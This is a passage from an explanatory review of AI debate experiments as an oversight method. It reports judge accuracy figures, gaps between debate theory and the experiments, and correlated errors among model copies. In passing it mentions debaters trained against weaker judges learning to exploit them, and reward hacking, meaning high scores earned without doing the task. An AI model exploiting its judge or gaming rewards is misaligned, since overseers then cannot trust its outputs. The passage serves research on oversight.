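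Carro and colleagues tested people as well as models on 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

Among the 92 people who read a debate, the number of right answers rose from 38 (41.3 per cent) to 53 (57.6 per cent). With a single consultant, the share of right answers fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The debate result is good evidence of an improvement, but the final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may be no better than tossing a coin. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it together, improved from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, but that gain was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected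 for the number of tests.

Model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

The researchers also instructed some model judges to hold a false belief. Under this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer 13.1 per cent of the time before a debate and 8.1 per cent afterwards. This may show only that the model followed its instructions, so it is weak evidence about how debate affects mistakes that models make on their own.

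### Where the experiments depart from the theory

Debate theory concerns judges with less computing power than the debaters, but the judges in the hidden-passage experiments mainly lacked information. More computing power would not have let them work out what the passage contained. The programming and puzzle experiments are closer to the theory because the judge had the whole problem.

In the theory, debaters narrow their dispute to one small point that the judge can settle reliably. The judges in these experiments instead read a whole exchange and formed an overall opinion, which leaves more room for bias. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that model judges favour answers because of their position or length, or because the judge wrote them. A judge's preference for its own style should matter little when both debaters are copies of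 the same model, but it could matter more when the judge grades a single answer from a closely related model, as in all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings.

Theorems about debate apply to even the most skilful possible liar, but experimenters have mostly used models that were not trained to win debates. A trained liar might fool judges more often. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task as intended) compared with training on another model's ratings.

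Repetition also helps less than it does in an interactive proof, where each round uses fresh random numbers. If 101 judges each had a 57.6 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 94 per cent of the time. But on a question that most judges get wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with the same weights, data and training may produce more correlated work than people do.

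Carro and colleagues found that seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than three, whether they voted or discussed the question. Discussion lowered the accuracy of the seven copies from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, though this change could be due to chance. In panels of seven judges drawn from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent.
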